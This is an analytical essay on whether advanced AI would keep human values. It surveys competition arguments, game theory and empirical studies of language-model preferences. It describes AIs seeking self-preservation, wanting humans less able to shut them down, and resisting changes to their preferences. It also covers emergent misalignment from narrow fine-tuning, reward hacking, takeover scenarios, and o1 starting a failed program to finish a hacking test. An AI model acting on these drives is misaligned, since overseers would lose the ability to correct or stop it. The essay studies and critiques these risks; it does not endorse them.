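Fear keeps people away from cliffs and makes them lock their doors. An AI could avoid danger by estimating risks instead, and it would have good reason to, since survival and resources help with almost any goal. It would therefore probably protect itself, perhaps by storing copies in several places and guarding its power supply. But it might have nothing like the peace of mind that people get from being safe.

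But sharing this value wouldn't make the AI an ally, just as wanting the same land deed didn't make the mining company and the conservation trust allies. People with secure control of their power stations could switch the AI off, so the AI might want them to be less secure.

### What competition might remove

If many AIs exist, the values that last will also depend on which AIs compete successfully. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could go badly, both involving *uploads*, which are minds copied from human brains onto computers.

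In one scenario, uploads discover that they can hire specialized modules to do their thinking. One rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts. Another pays a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hires an executive module to make its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end, there may be a rich and technologically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious.

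In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but have stopped doing anything enjoyable. People spend time on jokes, love, games, art, dancing and friendship because wanting to do these things helped their ancestors. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think it will keep helping. The most successful workers of the future might do only dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

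People today can be inefficient and still survive, partly because they reproduce slowly and don't try to have as many children as possible. An upload could copy itself almost instantly. If the number of uploads grew faster than the economy, average income would fall until uploads could barely afford to run, and those that took time off to dance might not survive.

Art and play could survive if they were useful for showing off. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can survive with, and writing poetry may advertise a good mind in the same way. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would preserve them. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which software doesn't need. An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, which could make displays unnecessary. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the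 American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth.

Bostrom argues that evolution's past record is a poor reason for confidence, not that any of this will happen. Even if life nearly always died out before producing intelligent beings, any beings who examined that record would live on a planet where it hadn't. He also points out that agents who enjoy themselves might survive as a shrinking minority, or by joining an alliance that promised to protect them.

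He thinks that if competition does tend to remove what we value, the only reliable remedy is a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could, for instance, tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that still have hobbies. A singleton could do this without falling behind rivals, as a single country would, because it would have none. But a singleton with the wrong values would be dangerous, because no rivals could restrain it.

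### What competition might create

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he points out that human values came out of the same kind of competition that is supposed to destroy them. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one kind has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, which keeps many species in existence.

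Competition also favours cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. Millidge thinks many of our feelings evolved to keep such groups together. Affection makes us help friends who will later help us. Anger makes us punish cheats, and envy makes us resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. He thinks play and curiosity instead drive animals to explore. Other mammals have versions of all these feelings. Societies distil them into ideas such as kindness and justice. Millidge suggests that a society of many AIs might develop something similar, just as unrelated animals sometimes evolve the same solution to a problem.

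He lists six conditions under which this happens and is frank about his doubts that AIs would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Would AIs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can then restrain any member that cheats | The gaps between AIs might become very large |
| Gains from working together | Without them, there is no point in cooperating | An AI that wants only paperclips has little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
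| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | AIs might read one another's minds so well that nobody could cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Agents can reward and punish past behaviour | Probably, since AIs could remember more and for longer than people |
| Good communication | Large groups need it to cooperate | Probably, since AIs could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on simple rules such as "don't steal" | AIs might be able to calculate the best time to betray someone in each case |

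Millidge adds that AIs might merge with one another, and then it would no longer be clear who was cooperating with whom. He also notes that an AI more powerful than anyone else, but not more powerful than everyone else combined, would still have to worry about the others forming an alliance against it.

Some of these doubts are about AIs cooperating too much. If AIs could never cheat, they would have no use for anger at cheats, and they might work together perfectly without many of the values that hold human groups together. Millidge accepts that these values would largely disappear in that case, though he thinks this might be good. He also worries about AIs with enough computing power to calculate when to cooperate and when to cheat. They might still build something recognizable as a civilization, but they wouldn't have values as moral philosophers understand them.

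### Cooperation without affection

Game theorists study cooperation with a game called the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two AIs trade with each other, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

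Now suppose that after each trade there is a probability δ that they will meet again, and that each AI will never again be honest with a partner that has cheated it. Staying honest with such a partner earns on average

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An AI that cheats gets 5 the first time and 1 every time after that, for an average total of

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty earns at least as much as cheating if δ, the chance of meeting again, is 1/2 or more. If δ is 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating 14. If it is only 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and cheating 5.25. A more forgiving strategy, called *tit for tat*, starts out honest and then copies the partner's last move. With these payoffs, it requires δ to be at least 2/3, because a partner could otherwise gain by alternating between cheating and honesty.

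This supports Millidge's claim that selfish agents can have good reason to cooperate. But the calculation is the same whether the two AIs like each other, hate each other or feel nothing, so it gives them reason to be honest and to punish cheats, but not to care about each other's welfare.

The calculation also shows why equal power matters. Suppose one AI is so strong that its partner can't risk punishing it and has to keep trading honestly. If the strong AI cheats only once, it earns 5 the first time and 3 each time after that, for a total 2 higher than if it had always been honest. It would therefore cheat however likely they were to meet again. Humans could be in the weaker partner's position.

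AIs might not even need to meet repeatedly to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which reads the other player's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Researchers at MIRI proved that any two FairBots will cooperate, even if their code is completely different. People can't read an AI's mind this way, so AIs could use such methods to deal with one another and leave humans out.

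### Would it be real friendship?

The participant who cited Schmidhuber's mistake in the online discussion of Millidge's talk thinks Millidge makes a similar one. This critic argues that affection and play may be better than nothing for winning a competition, but are far from the best ways to win. An AI that acquired more computer chips could make more copies of itself, which would already want the same things.

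The critic also distinguishes caring about a friend from having a habit of cooperating. Habits can change quickly. As a child, the critic learned to ask their parents for lifts, then dropped the habit almost at once when it stopped being useful, and people change how they walk when they put on high heels. Neither an AI that cooperated out of habit nor one that recalculated whether to cooperate each time would be a real friend, though the first might take slightly longer to betray an ally.

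This is a good objection to treating rules of thumb as values, but some of an AI's habits might be harder to drop. Evolution turned affection from a useful strategy into something people want for its own sake, and training might do the same. Much could depend on when the AI comes under pressure to cooperate. If that happens while training is still shaping its goals, cooperation could become one of them. An AI that could already plan well when the pressure began would cooperate only as long as it saw that doing so was useful.

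Affection also comes in degrees. Another participant suggests that in its simplest form, it might mean only that an agent associates certain companions with good things, such as food. In its fullest form, it includes seeking out particular people, feeling better in their company and wanting their lives to go well. Evolution in a different environment might repeatedly produce the simplest form without ever producing the fullest.

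Several participants doubt that humans would benefit even if AIs became fond of one another. One compares a society of AIs to a society of corporations. Companies' ability to build reputations and make agreements is useful, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another points out that evolution made humans kind mainly to others of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. Someone who seems to be Millidge largely accepts these points in a reply, saying that cooperation is likely in many circumstances but needn't include humans or lead to the values we consider good.

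### A future shared by many AIs

Carlsmith asks whether a future shaped by many agents would be better than one shaped by a single agent, if none of them has exactly your values. He says people often expect it to be, but he hasn't found a convincing explanation why. The AIs might divide up the universe. If one filled its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins, the result would be more varied than a universe of paperclips but no better for anyone who valued friendship.

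AIs that could make binding agreements might instead combine their goals and act as one. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips and had 99% of the bargaining power might merge with one that wanted staples, producing a single AI that gave paperclips a weight of 99% and staples 1%. Both could be better off than if they had fought. But friendship would have no weight in the combined goal, because it had none in either original goal.

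Carlsmith considers the possibility that small differences in values might be less dangerous if rivals stopped each AI from pursuing its goals to an extreme, though he has trouble thinking of a concrete example. He also takes seriously the idea that agents who have to live alongside one another, rather than retreat to separate territories, might create something healthier than any of them would have created alone. This is plausible for people, who have a lot in common to begin with, but it is harder to see why it would work for AIs that had nothing in common with us.

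The best reason to prefer many AIs is that some of them might hold human values. Millidge expects different developers to align their systems with different things, and hopes the overlap would be good for people. If most AIs cared at least a little about human friendship, they could band together against one that didn't. Even a small weight on something can preserve quite a lot of it, as with the curved resource limits in Cross and colleagues' model. But developers would have to build this concern for friendship into some of the AIs, because they couldn't rely on competition to produce it.

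### Which values are most likely to be shared?

The ranking below is a judgement about AIs with goals of their own. The likelihoods would change if training on human text gave those AIs human feelings.

| Value | How likely an AI is to share it | Reason | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Very likely for itself, much less likely for us | Survival and resources help with almost any goal | The AI has goals that take time to achieve |
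| Curiosity | Very likely to investigate, may or may not enjoy it | Knowledge is useful, and training may reward exploring | If training produces a love of discovery, the AI keeps it |
| Fairness | Likely toward equals, doubtful toward the weak | Punishing cheats makes cooperation pay | AIs have similar power and expect to meet again |
| Friendship | Possible between AIs, unlikely toward humans | Loyal allies are useful, but affection isn't the only way to get them | AIs can secure loyalty by inspection or contract |
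| Happiness | Unlikely | An agent can learn from mistakes without pleasure or pain | Training by reward doesn't make the AI value pleasant feelings |
| Novelty | Unlikely, except as a means | Exploration stops paying once an agent has found the best option | The best option doesn't keep changing |
| Beauty | Unlikely in a form we would recognize | Many different tastes could guide discovery equally well | Useful tastes don't all resemble ours |
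| Humour | Very unlikely | It seems to depend on accidents of human prehistory | Whatever work it does, an AI can do without finding things funny |

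## What do the values of present AI systems show?

That ranking concerns AIs in general, but companies train today's most capable systems on an enormous amount of human writing. A language model first learns to predict the next word in books, articles and conversations, all of which reflect human values. The model may take on some of those values or only learn to describe them. Researchers have begun to test which of these happens, though each kind of test has weaknesses.

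### Values borrowed from text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen gives a hopeful account that begins with living things, which must keep taking in food and rebuilding their parts or die. Natural selection favoured organisms that could tell in advance what would help or harm them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks even our sense of beauty and fairness grew out of old instincts like this.

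A language model does not maintain itself. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore it. Its goals come from its users, and developers keep the models that users find helpful. Heylighen thinks this selects for something closer to servility than ambition, so he doesn't expect such models to pursue survival, dominance or resources. He worries more about flattery, because some chatbots have encouraged disturbed users in their delusions.

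Heylighen argues that language models have "acquired preferences", learned largely from text, instead of inherent values. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with "morally wrong" and will almost certainly not continue with "a type of motor sport", because hardly any author would write that. The model relies on these probabilities, which already reflect what people think is good, instead of listing every possible answer and scoring each one for goodness. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

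Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, because he thinks that only a mind with many values can narrow down its options enough to plan well. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60 (roughly 4 × 10^88) possible games. No computer could examine them all, and real life has far more possibilities than chess. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, sunspots, nesting birds and countless other things, so he doesn't expect a single-minded optimizer to threaten anyone.

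Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen's argument. AlphaZero's only goal is to win, and it plays better than any human without examining 10^88 games. By playing against itself, it learned which positions are promising. That is the kind of filter Heylighen says intelligence needs, but it serves one goal and doesn't come from human values. A planner needs shortcuts, but they don't have to include any concern for people.

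The argument from text also has a problem. Crime novels are full of criminal plans, although Heylighen thinks published writing rarely contains them. A model that predicts Shakespeare well has to predict both Iago's lines and Desdemona's. Human writing may therefore teach a model to sound like almost any kind of person, and the kind it usually sounds like would then depend on what developers do next.

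### What training for success could add

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. Some of the reward comes from people's ratings, and some can come from success at a task, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

Heylighen compares reinforcement learning to evolution, since both keep what succeeds and discard what fails. The values that training favours therefore depend on what counts as success. If success means finishing the task, training could favour getting around obstacles and holding on to whatever the task requires, whether or not any author recommended this. Heylighen accepts that *reward hacking* is a real problem. In reward hacking, a system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A system can discover a loophole by trial and error even if nothing in its training text describes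 one.

The CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin, which shows that reward can produce a goal nobody intended. Unlike that agent, a language model has already learned human concepts from text, and these may make it more likely to adopt the intended goal. So the argument establishes that training for success could add new goals to those a model learned from text, but not that it usually does, or that the new goals would override the old ones if they conflicted.

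### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices were coherent enough to form a system of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

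To turn the answers into numbers, they gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of numbers predicts a model's choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

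The larger models ranked events consistently. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three events. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

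Some of the preferences were oddly human. Given a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, discounted the future *hyperbolically*, as people tend to do. A hyperbolic discounter values money that arrives in n months at 1/(1 + kn) of what it would be worth now. If k is 0.1, a one-month delay reduces the money's value by about 9%, and a five-year delay leaves 14% of it. Discounting by the same 9% every month would leave only 0.3% after five years. A chatbot has no living expenses, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o copied the pattern from human writing.

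Models also seemed to value some things as means. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting points led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. If a model values the starting points only as means, the utilities it assigns them should follow from these probabilities, as in the penicillin calculation. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

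### What the rankings contained

The most disturbing results concern human lives. For each nationality, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and worked out how many lives of one nationality had the same utility as one life of another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. About ten Christian lives were worth the life of one atheist. The model also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, it may deny that it values one country's people more than another's.

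These rankings therefore preserved concern for human life, since more lives were better than fewer, but not the principle that everyone's life counts equally. The exact ratios are less reliable than they look, because the curve depends on the logarithm of N and a small gap in utility can become a large ratio. The utilities ran from about −3 to 3, and if a were 0.2, a gap of 0.46 would produce a ratio of ten to one. The question was also about the state of the world that each observation *implied*, so a model might have responded partly to what the news suggested about a country.

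Another difficulty is that models sometimes chose the same letter even when the order of the options was swapped. In these cases GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between the options when the model has to choose. They average the results from the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split and makes the model's other choices easier to predict. Their interpretation is reasonable, but some of the consistency in the models' choices depends on it.

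### Do models act on these preferences?

If a person would rather a sponsor fund a children's hospital than a yacht, we might expect them to try harder when the hospital's funding depends on their work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models, using outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, so these models had consistent rankings too.

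The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The instructions said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other models judged the pieces in pairs without knowing which outcome was tied to each piece.

Across 8,400 pairs, the piece with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because telling them how important it was to perform well raised the win rate to 76.8%. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%.

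This is strong evidence against treating the rankings as motives, at least for this kind of work. The one exception is that the models responded to outcomes that almost anyone would call harmful. Their work then won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So an aversion that developers deliberately trained, unlike the rankings in the choice experiment, seems to have affected the work.

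Other experiments have found effects on behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive the money. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, since a preference could affect whether a model keeps working but not the quality of what it writes.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made the choices more consequential by having 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models shared a number of preferences, including technical jobs over real estate and explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. They also liked leisure, which the training objectives don't explain. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection for usefulness explains all of a model's preferences, but it fits the idea that models copy people, who write fondly about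 time off.

These experiments show which tasks models choose, but we need further evidence to connect those choices to the values on a list. A model that chooses to explain a concept rather than advise someone about their marriage may still value relationships, just as many people who love their friends would make the same choice.

### Wording and setting

It would be odd to call a model's preferences values if a slight change of wording reversed them. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and found that the models' rankings stayed much the same when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typing errors, were phrased differently, used labels other than "A" and "B", or came after long records of software work.

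Critics have found less stability elsewhere. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined studies that survey models about cultural values. Such studies usually assume that the answers reflect the model rather than the survey's design, and that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Khan and colleagues tested these assumptions and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes in five settings where people might use a model, and argues that the setting reshapes the model's preferences.

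These results are compatible, because a ranking may stay the same despite typing errors and still change when the model has a different job to do. A doctor may also give different advice at work and at home, but the doctor's friends could probably say what the two have in common. We don't yet know whether a model's answers in different settings share an underlying basis that could be called its values.

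People's judgements shift with wording too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people gave different harm ratings to two wordings of the same request to an AI, which suggests that they were forming a judgement on the spot instead of reporting a settled one. Sensitivity to wording therefore does not prove that a model has no values. Developers also use ratings of this sort to teach models what people want, so a model could learn human inconsistency along with human values.

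### Values in ordinary conversations

Most users don't ask about anything like a forced choice between a kayak and world poverty. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. Another copy of Claude then identified the values in each answer. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested asking for different duties, the second copy might record "personal agency".

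The result was a list of 3,307 values, but a few of them appeared far more often than the rest.

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

Most of these values are those of a good employee. The values that people consider central to life appeared mainly when the subject called for them. For example, Claude's advice about relationships stressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". "Child safety" and "patient wellbeing" are also on the list. Huang and colleagues found some equivalent for every value in Schwartz's theory, so Claude seems able to express nearly everything his questionnaires measure.

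Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. When Claude resisted strongly, the user usually wanted something harmful or unethical, and Claude was more likely to state its principles openly. A few conversations contained values such as "dominance" and "amorality". Huang and colleagues suspect that some of these users had found ways around Claude's training.

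Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time, although a model trained to be helpful may be too quick to see helpfulness in a conversation. A more basic problem is that the study defines a value as whatever consideration seems to guide an answer. A bank clerk's letters to customers would show plenty of professionalism and be good evidence of how the clerk treats customers, but they would show very little about whether the clerk loved anyone. Similarly, the study shows a lot about how Claude behaves as an assistant, but not what it would do if it no longer had that role.

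Models also don't express the values of a typical person. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used Schwartz's values to compare leading models with respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey. Most of the models came closest to a type of person who makes up only 10.5% of respondents. The answers of models that companies keep private were 86.7% further from the human average than two people's answers typically are from each other, and those of models that anyone can download were 42.7% further. According to the paper, this is because training amplifies the values people publicly approve of. Heylighen may therefore be right that models absorb human values, but these are closer to the values people think they should have than to the values most people do have.

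Developers also state which values they intend a model to have, as Anthropic does in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude. Heylighen expects that giving models such ethical rules will help make them more reliable. A constitution is good evidence of what a company is aiming for, but only a model's behaviour can show whether the training succeeded. The conversations that Huang and colleagues studied took place almost a year before this version appeared, so they can't show whether it worked.

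### Small changes with broad effects

Even if a model has learned good values from text, it may easily lose them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave models some further training on examples of insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model give misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social issues, although none of these topics appeared in the code examples. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

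After the change, a model could still refuse a direct request for something harmful even though its views on broader questions had gotten worse. A developer who tested only for such refusals might conclude that its values were intact.

Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in models from three different families, and it took remarkably little to cause it. A language model consists largely of *matrices*, which are grids of numbers. One experiment used a *rank-1 adapter*, which changes a matrix W by adding the product of two lists of numbers, u and v:

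W′ = W + uvᵀ.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers, but u and v together contain only 8,192.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, as models answered some questions much worse than others. A model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a question, helped to predict from before the harmful training how badly it would answer each question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general, but found no strong example.

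One explanation is that the models had already learned from text what careless or malicious people are like, and the extra training made them respond more like such people. The result about activations fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If this explanation is correct, Heylighen is right about where the models' values come from, but this is less comforting than he suggests, because the models learn bad values from human writing as well as good ones.

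These experiments also support part of the reply to Heylighen, since training on one narrow task changed what models said about unrelated subjects. But the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples. Rewarding a model for writing code that works may have a different effect, or none.

Training can also shift preferences in a better direction. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The share of test questions on which it agreed with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased. However, a larger language model played the six citizens for each question, using profiles based on American census data. The result therefore shows that training can change preferences, but not that the new ones were what Americans would want.

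### Do the trends continue?

We have to infer the values of far more capable systems from how values change as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models agreed with one another more, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. Larger models also gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions. Models showed a moderate preference for power that didn't involve force, and this didn't change with size.

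The least reassuring trend is that larger models were more opposed to having their strongest preferences reversed. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of events, one of which the model preferred, and described a future in which its preference was reversed. They then compared the strength of the original preference with how much the model disliked the reversal. The result resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals, but they note that it doesn't show present models resisting any actual change. The models may also be reflecting the human writing they were trained on, since many people would say they didn't want to stop caring about what they care about most.

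Wang and colleagues tested newer models and also found that preferences became stronger and more coherent as capability increased. If that continues, future systems may have preferences that can be called values much more clearly than those of today's systems, but the trend doesn't show what those values would be. All of these experiments test models that depend on people, mostly by asking the models to make choices or write things that people can check. They can't show what a system would do if it could reshape the world without anyone's help, and a system with values unlike ours could have good reason to behave well until then.

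Even Heylighen is not optimistic about every possible AI. If AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection might begin to favour those that spread fastest over those that people found useful. He thinks such agents could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity.

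## Could human values survive under an AI that does not share them?

An AI that competed with people for electricity might still leave them enough to live on. People could then go on living by their values even if the AI shared none of them, which would preserve those values in the second sense. If people died out, other beings might still be happy or have friends, which would preserve human values in the third sense.

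### A trillionth part of kindness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But in an online exchange with Soares, he objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all just for their atoms. He says that people kill cows, but not for arbitrarily small gains, and he thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. He uses "kindness" to mean only this willingness to devote some resources to whatever weak agents happen to exist. Soares accepts that if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to this in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

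Christiano asks why anyone would be confident that an AI would spend less than that, when the one highly intelligent species we know of spends at least a million times more. He argues that the more varied a mind's preferences are, the more chances there are for some of them to be kind. If an AI has 200 drives, each with an independent 1% chance of including a little kindness, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the chance for each drive were one in a million, the chance that at least one includes kindness would be only 0.02%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and drives produced by the same training would probably not be independent.

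According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors traded favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if ten separate things made humans kinder, other minds will probably have some of their own. Language models imitate kind people, and training rewards them for at least appearing kind. He concedes that AI differs in one important way, because developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter, whereas evolution shaped our feelings before we were very intelligent. If kindness were a real handicap in training for long enough, an AI would eventually lose it.

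Another participant pointed out that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, such as enjoying power over others. The calculation with 200 drives applies equally to cruelty. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want, and was arguing only that it might not be indifferent to us.

### Kind in the wrong way

Soares's main reply is that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and most of them wouldn't give us what we want. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. He suspects that people who met a young alien species would treat it similarly. An AI might therefore use the trillionth of its resources it spent on us to turn us into something it liked better. Even an AI that tried only to satisfy our preferences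 would face hard choices, such as whether giving a baby what it wants includes letting it grow up.

Christiano thinks this overstates how hard ordinary decency is, because most people would try something else if they found that the creatures they were helping hated the help. Soares is more worried about a series of changes that people would accept one at a time but that would lead somewhere they would never have chosen. He compares this to letting teenagers commit permanently to their current philosophy. Another participant in the discussion asked why a kind but uncertain AI wouldn't just leave people alone.

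Caring about creatures that exist also differs from wanting their kind to continue. One participant hates factory farming and would spend a large part of their money to end it, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI could similarly care about existing humans without wanting humanity to continue.

The exchange shifted Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random drives would keep people alive but alter them. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain of extinction, but a much weaker reason to expect that people would keep their values, because that requires a particular kind of kindness.

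### What the sunlight figure settles

People who expect superintelligence to be harmless often say that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that a small cost is still a cost. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth's daylight, it would have to leave a gap. If r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, Earth intercepts this fraction of the Sun's output:

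πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over.

The size of the solar system is not enough to protect us, because an AI that cared nothing for people would still do very slightly better by closing the gap. Yudkowsky says he intends the comparison to show only this narrow point, and that whether the AI wants to help matters far more than how many resources it has.

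But the figure doesn't show that an AI wouldn't want to help, and very little kindness would be enough. A billionth of the Sun's output would cover the gap twice over, although a trillionth would cover only about 0.2% of it. An AI that cared could also find ways to keep people alive with less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need around 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

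But a small weight doesn't guarantee even a small share of resources. In Cross and colleagues' model, the share depends on the kind of resource limits the AI faces. An AI that cared about us a billionth as much as about its main goal might spend a billionth of its energy on us, or none.

The AI might also have to give up more than the gap. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that an AI could use mass-energy to make computers. An AI that planned to take the Sun apart would give up far more than 4.5 parts in ten billion by leaving it alone, though it could perhaps light Earth some other way. It might also want Earth's metals early on, when they were easiest to reach. Christiano himself thinks rapid industrialization could kill billions.

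Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI that wants all the energy it can get. He thinks companies will build one, because a system that gives up easily earns less money. His example is a hacking test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured control system, started the program itself and made it reveal the secret text o1 was meant to find. This is good evidence that training can make a system persistent, but o1 was still doing its assigned task, and persistence at a task is very different from wanting all the energy available.

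### When trade protects the weaker side

People might hope to work for the AI in exchange for sunlight. According to the economic law of *comparative advantage*, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
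| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Both countries save time by trading, even though Freedonia makes everything faster. But the table compares trading only with leaving each other alone. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and make more hot dogs there than Sylvania would ever sell it, it might gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived. Many were sent to glue factories anyway, because their work was no longer worth the hay they ate. Trade would protect people only while their work was worth more to the AI than what it could make from the resources that keep them alive, or while seizing those resources would take too much effort.

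### Sharing power with AIs

People could also give AIs a reason to cooperate by offering them a share of power. In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial stages on the way to very advanced AI when humans and AIs have roughly equal power. He is interested in arrangements that would give AIs with different values an incentive to work with humans as part of a fair and legitimate project, rather than only for human ends.

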